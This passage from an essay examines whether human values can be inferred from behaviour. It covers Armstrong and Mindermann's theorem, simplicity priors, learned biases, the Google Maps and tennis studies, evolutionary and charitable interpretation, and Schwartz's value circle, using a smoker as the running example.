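The two sets of scores imply different behaviour in other settings. Suppose the shop sells only nicotine-free cigarettes, which leave the smoker craving whether or not she smokes. If the pleasure scores are right, she keeps buying them, since each one is still worth 4. The relief scores imply that she stops, because each one takes away a point and brings no calm. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant. The two kinds of cigarette provide such environments here. An economist who thinks that smokers enjoy cigarettes and one who thinks that they smoke mostly to avoid withdrawal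 could both accept this test, provided they agree that she is rational.

When economists can't run such a trial, they often assume the score of one action in each situation. In Rust's study of bus engines, for example, the cost of a replacement engine was part of the model. Kang regards such assumptions as a harmless convention that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, whereas Rawat and Rust call them "far from innocuous". The smoker's case supports Rawat and Rust. An analyst would naturally score walking past as 0 in both situations, and would therefore arrive at the pleasure scores. If the smoker smokes for relief, his model will fit all her past purchases but wrongly predict that she will go on buying nicotine-free cigarettes.

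### Beliefs and rewards together

So far the observer has known what the smoker believes about the consequences of smoking. If he also has to infer her beliefs, her behaviour gives him far too little information. In the example, he has only two probabilities, that she buys when craving and that she buys when calm. To explain them he needs nine unknowns: four scores, four beliefs about how likely each action is to leave her calm, and the weight she puts on later rewards.

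An analyst can solve for some of the nine if he fixes the others. Rawat and Rust describe a study that recovered what professional tennis players believe about their own serves. The researchers could do this because they assumed that a server wants to win the game. Economists who want to infer rewards usually fix the beliefs, by assuming that people's expectations match the true probabilities. That assumption can be wrong for smokers. A woman who cares a great deal about her health but thinks cigarettes are harmless may buy as many packets as a woman who knows the risk and cares little. An analyst who assumes that both know the risk will conclude that neither cares much. He could discover the mistake by asking both women how risky they think smoking is.

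Even someone who knows an agent's goal can't always infer its beliefs from its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that chooses between two treatments. It always picks the one it expects to work better, observers can measure how well each works, and the system's beliefs about the patients it has treated are correct. It then meets patients taking a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs about the role of blood pressure. Both fit all the observations, but they imply opposite choices of treatment for the new patients.

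### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the person is rational but otherwise make the observer's task as easy as possible. He already knows the person's whole policy, written π, which specifies what she would do in every situation. For the smoker, this includes what she would do with nicotine-free cigarettes or on the day after a friend's funeral. He can predict her perfectly, so he would learn nothing by watching her for longer.

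He wants to split the policy into two parts. One is a reward function *R*, which gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The other is a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of her reasoning, including her biases, weakness of will and slips. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her policy π if *p*(*R*) = π, meaning that the planner turns that reward function into exactly what she does.

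**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

*Proof.* Let *p* be the planner that puts out π whatever reward function it takes in.

A second part of the theorem, which is true by definition, is that for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so.

A complete account of what the smoker would do is therefore compatible with every possible reward function, including one that scores lung cancer highest. Her response to nicotine-free cigarettes no longer settles what she values. If she stops buying them, someone can still maintain that she loves them and is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with the earlier ambiguity, which an observer could resolve by watching a rational agent in enough environments. They regard their theorem as an instance of Hume's point that no one can derive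 an "ought" from an "is" without further assumptions, treating her behaviour as the "is" and her goals as the "ought".

### Five explanations of one smoker

The smoker buys cigarettes when she is craving and walks past when she is calm. All five pairs in this table are compatible with that policy.

| Pair | Scores while craving (buy, walk past) | Scores while calm (buy, walk past) | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
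| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Produces this policy whatever the scores |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the higher score |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the lower score |
| Wants to quit | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Takes the higher score when calm and the lower when craving |
| Wants to smoke | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher score when craving and the lower when calm |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the first three "degenerate". The indifferent smoker wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. The greedy smoker wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, so she never makes a mistake. The anti-greedy smoker hates everything she does and always picks what she hates most.

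The degenerate pairs are easy to dismiss, since nobody means anything like this by "what she values". In the discussion after Armstrong's talk on the result, the researcher Daniel Filan suggested that people have a richer notion of preference than "whatever produces the decisions". Armstrong agreed, and said that each further assumption about preferences rules out many possibilities, but not yet enough of them.

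Filan's objection would not rule out the last two pairs, because people do hold both views. These pairs match the two reasons for deleting some of the smoker's choices under Bernheim and Rangel's method. Either craving makes her act against her wish to quit, or she wants to smoke but fails to foresee, just after a cigarette, that she will want the next one.

### How badly a helper could go wrong

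Suppose someone wants to help the smoker get what she wants and knows only her policy. Regret is the difference between the reward he could have obtained for her and the reward he did obtain. If V(*h*, *R*) is the total reward that his own policy *h* can be expected to bring her, and V\*(*R*) is the most that any policy could bring, then

Reg(*h*, *R*) = V\*(*R*) − V(*h*, *R*)

Whatever policy he follows, some reward function gives him at least half of the largest regret that anyone could have:

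max<sub>*R*</sub> Reg(*h*, *R*) ≥ ½ max<sub>*h*′, *R*</sub> Reg(*h*′, *R*)

To see why, take the reward function *R* with the largest gap between the best possible total, *H*, and the worst, *L*. If the helper's policy gets a total of *x* and *R* is what she wants, his regret is *H* − *x*. But her behaviour is equally compatible with −*R*, which reverses the sign of every score. The worst policy under *R* is then the best, and his regret is *x* − *L*. The two regrets add up to *H* − *L*, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Suppose he must either bring her cigarettes or hide them, and the right choice scores 1 and the wrong one −1. He can limit his expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, but he can't guarantee anything lower.

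Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from a paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues on faulty reward signals. NIPS (2018), a machine-learning conference, published a referee's report with Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, and the referee thought that adapting the bound had taken little work. The bound is also a worst case over every conceivable reward function. A helper who is sure that she doesn't want lung cancer can do much better than the bound, but he didn't learn that from her policy alone.

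### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, for example, and a sensible person draws the smoothest. One might hope to choose between pairs of planner and reward function by simplicity too, since "she wants to quit but craving gets the better of her" sounds simpler than "she hates everything she does and always picks what she hates most".

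To test this hope, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, and this takes only a few extra lines of code, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A few extra lines can also turn any program for the policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, these lines set all the scores to zero and make the planner ignore them. For the greedy pair, they give a score of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and make the planner choose the highest score.

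Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's policy is a million characters long, and each of these conversions takes a hundred. Then every compatible pair is at least 999,900 characters long, and the degenerate pairs can be written in at most 1,000,100. A sensible pair could therefore be at most 200 characters shorter than the degenerate ones.

Reversing the signs also adds little to the description. The reverse of a planner, −*p*, treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative, so −*p* acting on −*R* produces the same behaviour as *p* acting on *R*. If (*p*, *R*) is compatible with her policy, so is (−*p*, −*R*), which takes only a couple of extra minus signs to write. The smoker who wants to quit and the smoker who wants to smoke are related in this way. Reversing the first planner gives the second, and reversing the first set of scores ranks buying above walking past in both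 situations, as the second set does. We could hardly choose between the two accounts by preferring the shorter description.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Asking only for a simple reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose scores are all zero, and asking only for a simple planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But someone could then build a hybrid that is indifferent in half the situations and greedy in the other half.

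### What is proved and what is conjectured

Theorem 1 and the compatibility of the three degenerate pairs hold without conditions. The claims about length are also proved, but they depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a million characters. Choosing the shortest pair would then give the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions between pairs are short. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

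Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three reasons for believing it. First, a sensible pair has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of human planning would have to include how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person after hearing an argument. A description that follows one person's judgements would have to include many accidents of that person's upbringing. Third, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for a very long time and have not found one.

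The sensible pair is complicated for these reasons, but so is the smoker's policy. The shortest program for the policy might work by giving her desires and biases and calculating what she would do. The sensible pair would then be the shortest pair, and the degenerate pairs, which have to contain a program for the policy, would be slightly longer. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a theory's initial probability for each extra binary digit, so an advantage of only twenty digits would make the sensible pair about a million times more probable than a rival.

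The NIPS referee who commented on the regret bound also called the submitted version's complexity assumption strong and unjustified, but was largely persuaded by the reply to the reviews. The published arguments give no good grounds to expect simplicity to pick out the right pair. This is a weaker claim than saying that simplicity would pick a wrong one. For the smoker who wants to quit and the smoker who wants to smoke, though, it is hard to see where even a twenty-digit difference would come from.

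### Narrower classes of planner

Nobody who infers preferences considers every possible planner. Most researchers assume that people are noisily rational, which excludes the anti-greedy smoker. One could therefore object that the problem the theorem describes does not arise in practice.

But the choice of planners can decide the result. In the earlier example, the smoker passed the shop on 30 days and bought a packet on 26 of them. If an analyst assumes that she is noisily rational and ignores whether she was craving, he will calculate that buying is worth ln(26/4), or about 1.9 points, more to her than walking past. He assumes her mistakes are random, so he concludes that she prefers whatever she does most often. If craving makes her act against her wishes almost every day, he will mistake the error for a preference, and more days of data will only make him more confident. Armstrong and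 Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing how repeated mistakes mislead this kind of inference.

How much an analyst can learn also depends on the planner he assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents that are still learning how to get what they want. If the analyst assumes only that the agent's average performance approaches the best possible, he can infer which action it prefers in each situation but nothing else about its preferences. If he assumes that the agent is noisily rational, he can estimate the whole reward function and bound the error. He can infer more under the second assumption because it treats the frequency of each mistake as a measure of how bad the mistake is.

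Evans and colleagues used a wider class of planners, which includes specific biases such as giving too much weight to the immediate future, and inferred the biases and preferences together. This is an improvement, and data can help to choose between planners within such a class. But if the class includes a planner that chooses badly when craving and none that chooses badly when calm, the analyst has already sided with those who think the smoker wants to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. Their theorem is about what follows without any such assumptions, and they expect that a few modest ones might be enough.

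### Predicting people and helping them

Some purposes don't require separating values from errors. A tobacco company can forecast its sales from the smoker's policy alone, and every compatible pair gives the same forecast. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, compares this with a joke theory in physics in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make the same predictions, so no observation could favour one over the other, and an engineer could use either.

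The post then argues that preferences are different, because someone may act on them. A friend who thinks the smoker wants to quit should steer her away from the shop when she is craving. If he thinks she wants to smoke, he should hand her a packet while she is calm, so she has one when she needs it. If she is greedy in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, he should leave her alone. A reader's comment gives a more alarming case. People who try heroin tend to behave afterwards as if they wanted it, so a machine might conclude that everyone wants heroin and that those who never try it are making a mistake.

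*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) quantifies the difficulty. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same record of a person's past, but a different action would be right in each. Any method that relies only on the record chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of the two right actions can't add up to more than one, so in at least one of the worlds the method is wrong at least half the time, however long the record is. The limit applies only to passive observation. A reliable statement from the person, an experiment, or a good reason to exclude one of the worlds could each remove it.

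### The Google Maps study

The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning shows how well the method can predict people's choices. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) wanted to recommend the routes travellers prefer, based on factors such as distance, road type and surface as well as time. They trained a reward function with 360 million adjustable numbers on 110 million trips and tested it on 10 million others from different dates. The previous method used expected travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

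Barnes and colleagues report in their summary that the new routes were 16 to 24 per cent better, meaning that the recommended route more often matched the traveller's actual route exactly. The share of exact matches rose from about 43 to about 50 per cent for drivers worldwide, a relative gain of 16 per cent, and from about 45 to about 56 per cent for mopeds and other two-wheelers in the test cities, a relative gain of 24 per cent. This is an independent check on how well the method predicts routes, because the method could have failed it and someone who rejects their account of what drivers want could still accept the result.

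The test provides less evidence about what drivers value. Barnes and colleagues describe a road in Nottingham that the map wrongly marked as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model accounted for this by giving the gated stretch a large bonus. Taken literally, the bonus means that drivers value passing the gate. Anyone who visits the road can see that the map is wrong, but the model's predictions were still good because an error in its scores cancelled the error in the map.

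Barnes and colleagues also made assumptions about mistakes before training began. They removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, partly to get rid of poor routes. But this might have removed drivers who took a long coastal road for the view as well as drivers who were lost. All the trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so some of the matches may show only that drivers follow directions. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the model will have learned some rewards that don't reflect travellers' true preferences.

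The study's most accurate model assumed that drivers weigh up every path for the next ten steps and then take the best-looking route for the rest of the way. Barnes and colleagues suggest that real drivers may think in a similar way. Predictive accuracy can therefore favour one planner over another when both aim for high scores. It can't favour either planner over its own reverse, which flips the sign of every score and looks for the lowest. The reversed planner would recommend the same routes and match the same 50 per cent of trips, so although nobody takes it seriously, their grounds for rejecting it must come from something other than the trip data.

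A driver may take the main road to work every day because she likes it, or because she has never noticed a quicker way through the back streets. A system that learns from her trips will predict the main road in either case and keep recommending it. For most drivers, though, the difference between preference and error is small, and the routes they take are usually reasonable to suggest.

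## Where the missing assumptions could come from

An observer can learn a person's values from her behaviour only if he already assumes something about how she turns values into actions. That assumption might come from tasks whose goal everyone knows, the workings of her brain, evolutionary biology, or what it means to understand a person at all. It can help check a theory of values only if people who disagree about her values can also accept it.

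### Tasks with a known goal

An observer could learn a person's biases from situations where her goal is clear, then use them to interpret situations where it isn't. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, consider a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that her only errors are random slips can't tell whether she wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. But suppose he has also seen her repeatedly run down a station platform and arrive just after the train has left. She clearly wanted to catch the train, so she probably underestimates how long things take, and he can allow for this when he interprets her work on the paper.

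In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, *p*(*R*) = π. The observer knows both the policy π and the reward function *R* for the trains, so he can narrow down the planner *p*. He then uses *p* to work out *R* for the paper.

Shah and colleagues tested this method on artificial demonstrators moving around small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned perfectly. Two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, though one of these foresaw the temptation and took a detour to avoid it. Another looked only a few steps ahead. Of the last two, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it and the other was underconfident. Six more demonstrators behaved in the same ways but with random noise. For each demonstrator, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planning, using 7,000 policies together with the true rewards. They then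 used the network to infer the rewards behind 1,000 other policies, and measured how much of the available reward an agent would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards.

| Method | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
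| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The method with no starting point was nearly useless for inferring what the demonstrators wanted, yet it was the best at predicting what they would do. When the experimenters moved the walls of the mazes, it predicted 72 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from perfect planning.

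Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed, because the neural network planned imprecisely. With an exact planning algorithm, the score for the perfect demonstrator rose from 87 to 98 per cent, so the approximation could lower the score more than learning the biases raised it. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, largely removed this obstacle by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. It recovered nearly all the available reward for every kind of demonstrator in the same mazes. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that only gestured towards where an object should go. A second robot, trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures, closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for a robot trained on the true rewards.

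Schwarzer and colleagues also proved that, under certain technical conditions, as the training data grow their method comes as close to the right answer as the behaviour allows. But the demonstrators must behave the same way when the method is used as they did in training, and someone must supply the true rewards for the training examples. In these experiments, the simulator supplied the rewards. To train the system on smokers, researchers would need a large group of smokers whose values they already knew.

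Shah and colleagues' method needs known rewards only for some tasks, which can be uncontroversial. But it also needs the assumption that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar situations, so that her errors in one carry over to another. They call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different rules of thumb, with different biases, for different tasks. All their demonstrators were programs designed to satisfy it.

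For the smoker, the known task might be a card game played for money. If she loses more when she is craving a cigarette, although she is trying just as hard to win, then craving makes her worse at getting what she wants, at least at cards. Someone who thinks she values smoking could accept this but deny that it applies in the shop, because buying a packet takes no concentration. Researchers could partly answer this objection by giving her other tasks with agreed goals, such as driving in a simulator or checking a bill. If craving impaired her in all of them, it would be more likely to impair her in the shop too. They couldn't confirm this directly, because they would already have to know what she wants in the shop.

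### Do tennis players only want to win?

Professional tennis looks like an ideal source of known goals, and *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025), a study of servers' beliefs that Rawat and Rust describe, treated it as one. The study examined whether professionals serve to the receiver's left, right or body. If both players chose as well as possible, a server would win equally often with any of his serve strategies, since otherwise he could switch to a better one. The data contradicted this, and most elite servers could have won significantly more often by serving differently.

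These servers are making mistakes if we assume they only want to win. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, drops that assumption for a related decision, how much risk to take with a serve. A bold serve is more likely to win the point outright but also more likely to miss, while a cautious one usually leads to a rally. Dupuy assumes that players choose perfectly but may enjoy winning a rally more than winning with an unreturned serve.

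Suppose a tennis player's bold second serve wins 51 points in 100, including 31 in rallies, while his cautious one wins 50, including 35 in rallies. If he cares only about winning, he should serve boldly. But if he values a point won in a rally a third more than any other, the bold serve scores 51 + 31/3, or about 61.3, and the cautious one scores 50 + 35/3, or about 61.7. An analyst can therefore explain the cautious serve either as a mistake about how to win or as a sensible choice by someone who likes rallies.

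Dupuy typically estimates a bonus of about a third. Of 151 professionals, 119 appeared to prefer winning in rallies, and the preference was statistically significant for 76 of them. Only three had a significant preference the other way. Dupuy calculates that the preference for rallies costs a player an average of about $33,000 in expected prize money at a US Open.

Dupuy also offers evidence from outside the serving data. Players often talk about enjoying themselves on court, and top professionals spend about 90 per cent of their practice on rallies from the back of the court, although servers win about 45 per cent of their points with unreturned serves. This is suggestive, but players also need rallies when receiving, so they have reason to practise them even without enjoying them. A better test would be to show a player his own figures. If he then served more boldly, his caution was probably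 a mistake. If he understood the figures and carried on as before, Dupuy's explanation would be more plausible. Without such a test, even the goal of winning at tennis is less certain than it seems, and few goals in ordinary life are as clear.

### The poker player's program

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest also using evidence about how an agent arrives at a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens. Going by the cards alone, the chance of that is 1 in 990, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and the better hand takes the money.

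She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will almost certainly win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Armstrong and Mindermann write out a program for each.

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
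|---|---|---|
| How she estimates her chance of winning | From the cards | From Bob's behaviour |
| When she calls | When the chance is above one half | When the chance is below one half |
| Her estimate in this hand | High | Low |
| What she does | Calls | Calls |

Anyone who could read Alice's program would apparently know what she wants. An observer could also wait for a hand in which she has seen Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people already make a great many normative assumptions when they interpret such behaviour. Reading the program seems to require fewer of these assumptions.

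Seeing the program helps only if the observer knows what the quantities inside it stand for. Suppose Alice runs the program in the right-hand column, which turns Bob's confident betting into the number 0.2, and she calls because 0.2 is less than one half. If the number is her estimate of her own chance of winning, she is trying to lose. If it is her estimate of the chance that Bob has the better hand, she thinks he is bluffing and is trying to win. Every step of the calculation is the same in both cases. A programmer can write "chance of winning" beside the number, but the label could be wrong, and brains have no labels. Computer scientists and philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem.

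A researcher could compare the number with the results of thousands of hands. If Alice wins about a fifth of the hands in which the number is 0.2, the researcher can reasonably treat it as her estimate of her own chance of winning. If it were her estimate of Bob's chance instead, she would be badly wrong most of the time. The researcher is assuming that Alice's beliefs are mostly accurate, which people could accept even if they disagree about whether she wants money or wants Bob to win.

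Neuroscientists have done something similar with craving. Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", which drives an animal towards something, from "liking", the pleasure it gets. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food but still lick their lips at a sweet taste. If researchers found strong signs of wanting and few of liking when the smoker buys a packet, this would count against the claim that she buys it for pleasure. It would not show that she doesn't value cigarettes. Someone who thinks that valuing a thing just means being moved to pursue it would take the signs of wanting as evidence that she does. Researchers also chose these two names by interpreting what animals do, so the brain evidence is not wholly independent of behaviour.

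### Evolved preferences

A doctor can tell that a heart is failing without asking what the patient values, because she knows what hearts do for the body. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an online essay for AI alignment researchers, proposes a biological standard for values too. It defines human values as the evolved adaptations that give people preferences about outcomes. Some of these are simple tastes, such as liking flowers and temperatures around 75°F. Others let people live together. Each of us might like to have all the money in the town's banks, but we also evolved to accept that almost all of it belongs to other people.

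The proposal is attractive because it explains how preferences can be mistaken. Our ancestors evolved as hunter-gatherers in Africa, and preferences that suited those conditions can do harm in others. A taste for sugar and fat was useful when both were scarce, but now it contributes to diabetes and heart disease. Evidence about primates, genes and prehistoric life also has nothing to do with any particular smoker, so both sides of the argument about her could accept it. The essay concedes that many current hypotheses in evolutionary psychology are plausible stories that researchers have found hard to test. It uses the field to define what to look for and leaves most of the search to future research.

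But the reason people came to want something need not be what they want now. Humans presumably evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet foods contained energy. A woman who buys diet cola wants the sweetness without the energy, and she isn't mistaken about her own values. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a similar objection to treating human biases as sensible behaviour in an ancestral environment. They say this assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false.

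The essay avoids the crudest version of this error because it counts the taste for sugar itself as a human value, rather than replacing it with a desire for descendants. But it needs a further reason to call the taste a mistake. Evolutionary origin can't supply that reason, since the smoker's craving and her fear of an early death both depend on evolved brain systems. If a mistake is whatever reduces the number of her descendants, a disease that kills her at seventy may hardly count as one. The essay acknowledges that evolutionary psychology "doesn't really answer" what to do about preferences that no longer suit our environment. It suggests asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which is a different standard and needs its own defence.

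A reader raises a related problem about morality, that evolved loyalties might favour one's own tribe over everyone else. The reply is that treating the whole species as the tribe makes sense in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons. This may be good advice, but it depends on the consequences for us today, and someone with strong tribal feelings might still not value strangers.

Evolutionary evidence could be more useful for the smaller task of suggesting which planners to consider. If other primates also chose small immediate rewards over larger later ones, an analyst would have some reason to consider planners with that tendency for the smoker. He would still have to decide whether her impatience was an error or reflected how much she cares about the future.

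### Charity in interpretation

Some philosophers think the observer doesn't need facts to justify his assumptions about the smoker, because they see certain assumptions about rationality as part of what it means to have values.

An interpreter who doesn't know the local language hears a woman utter the same words whenever it starts to rain, and concludes that they mean "it's raining". He can conclude this only because he assumes she can tell when it's raining. If she might be wrong about everything, he would have no way to work out what her words mean. In essays from the 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson defended this "principle of charity", that an interpreter should treat a speaker as largely consistent and right. He argued that interpreters must follow it, because if no interpretation makes a creature's attitudes largely reasonable, we have no grounds for saying that it has beliefs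 or desires at all.

David Lewis took up the same problem in his 1974 essay *Radical Interpretation*. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. For Lewis, the right answer is whichever best meets a set of constraints. For example, Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his actions, and they should be roughly what a person with his life history ought to believe and want. Daniel Dennett held that we attribute beliefs and desires to something by working out what it would do if it were rational, and that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really has them.

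On these views, Armstrong and Mindermann are wrong to treat rough rationality as a premise that an observer adds to the facts about a person. Someone who says that the smoker hates everything she does, and always picks what she hates most, is using the word "hates" differently from everyone else, so he hasn't found a rival theory of her values. This is a good answer to the theorem's stranger cases.

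Charity can also reveal values that a person has never acted on. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron whom he has never met would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom. The cousin presumably values his health and believes that scorpions sting, and people generally want whatever they think will protect what they care about. In a formula, the value of an outcome *o* to a person is

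V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*)

where r(*o*) is how much she values *o* for its own sake. Impact(*o*, *x*) is the difference she expects *o* to make to the chance of some other outcome *x*, multiplied by how much *x* matters to her.

Suppose a woman gives the enjoyment of smoking a value of 5 and lung disease a value of −100. If she thinks that smoking raises her chance of disease by one percentage point, smoking has a total value to her of 5 − 1 = 4, and she smokes. If she learned that the true increase was 15 points, the total would be 5 − 15 = −10, and she would stop. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should help such a person to smoke and leaves the question open, but her values are clear. The formula is less helpful for a smoker who knows the risk and buys cigarettes anyway, because either she values the enjoyment at more than 15 or she is not acting on her own valuation.

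### Two charitable readings of the smoker

A charitable interpreter can defend either the view that this better-informed smoker wants to smoke or the view that she wants to quit. In the earlier example, she passed the shop on 30 days and bought cigarettes on 26. If she wants to smoke, the 26 purchases make sense, but he has to explain away the four refusals. If she wants to quit, her regret and the clinic appointment she has booked make sense, but he has to explain the 26 lapses. Davidson himself thought that people sometimes act against their own better judgement, so the principle of charity allows the interpreter to treat the purchases as lapses. He could also suppose that she booked the appointment to please her family. He is trying to interpret her as reasonable overall, as far as possible, but the principle gives him no way to weigh 26 purchases against one appointment.

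Lewis and Dennett would respond differently to such a tie. Lewis believed that if two quite different interpretations ever met all the known constraints perfectly, this would show that we hadn't found all the constraints. In the 1980s he added the constraint that an interpreter should prefer natural desires to contrived ones. For example, we should interpret Karl as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. This rules out many bizarre interpretations that fit Karl's behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether he wants to smoke or wants to quit, because both desires are natural.

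Dennett accepted that ties could occur. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he argued that two interpreters might see different patterns in the same person's behaviour, each dismissing different parts of it as noise, and that there might be no deeper fact that makes one of them right. If this is true of the smoker, the correct theory of her values is that they are unsettled on this point. That would be a real finding about her, but it would not help a friend decide whether to hide her cigarettes.

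Interpreters may also disagree about what counts as reasonable. Lewis acknowledged that an interpreter has to go by his own opinion of what Karl ought to believe and want. To a health official who can't see why anyone would trade ten years of life for cigarettes, the smoker will make more sense as an addict trying to quit. To someone who enjoys smoking, she may make more sense as a person who likes it and feels guilty. Both are being charitable, and both have used their own views of what is worth wanting to decide what she wants.

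Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of rationality vary, including a study by the psychologist Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Miller traced the difference to their cultures' ideas of what a person is rather than to what they knew. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, whose participants disagreed about which answers to the Allais paradox were rational.

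People nevertheless often agree about one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A defender of charity could say that these shared assumptions belong to the concept of valuing and that the rest are personal opinion. This seems right about the man who drank weedkiller from the wrong bottle, since almost everyone would say he wanted something else. It also supports the judgement that the smoker doesn't want lung cancer. Both sides can use such judgements to test a theory of values, even if neither can prove them to a sceptic.

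The shared assumptions end roughly where the argument over the smoker begins. To go further, an interpreter would need more evidence about her, and in ordinary life he would get most of it by talking to her. Davidson's interpreter does the same, since he starts with the sentences that people accept as true.

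## What people say they value

Psychologists have used questionnaires about values since at least the 1930s, and the account they now use most is by Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist. It offers the best case for a descriptive account of values that evidence could refute. His claim is about how the goals that people call important fit together in every culture, not about whether a particular smoker wants to quit.

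### A circle of ten values

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. He distinguishes ten.

| Value | What a person who holds it wants |
|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people close to her |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of her culture or religion |
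| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking social rules |
| Security | Safety and stability for herself and her society |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Achievement | Success by her society's standards |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement |
| Self-direction | To think and act independently |

The list runs in a circle, so self-direction and universalism, at its two ends, are next to each other. Schwartz derives the order from what happens when people act on their values. Stimulation is far from tradition because people who seek novelty tend to neglect old customs. Achievement is next to power because success at work usually brings status too.

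This leads to two predictions. First, people who rate one value highly should also tend to rate its neighbours highly, and the tendency should weaken with distance around the circle. Second, anything else that values affect should be linked most strongly to one value and less strongly to values further from it. Suppose that voting for left-wing parties is linked most strongly to universalism and least to security. The link should then weaken steadily from universalism through benevolence, tradition and conformity to security, and also in the other direction, through self-direction and on to power. If left-wing voters cared a lot about tradition and very little about benevolence, that would count against the theory.

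Ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 orders, ignoring starting point and direction. The theory allows only one or two of these, since tradition and conformity share a sector. The prediction is still risky, even though many of the other orders would surprise anyone.

### How the questionnaire works

Schwartz first asked people to rate 57 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. This worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling, so he switched to asking respondents to compare themselves with descriptions of other people. The latest version, which Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested, has 57 one-sentence portraits, each of someone to whom a certain goal is important. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Four of the six options are degrees of similarity, because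 most people think it looks good to care about things. The portraits cover 19 values, with three portraits for each, and these values divide the original circle more finely.

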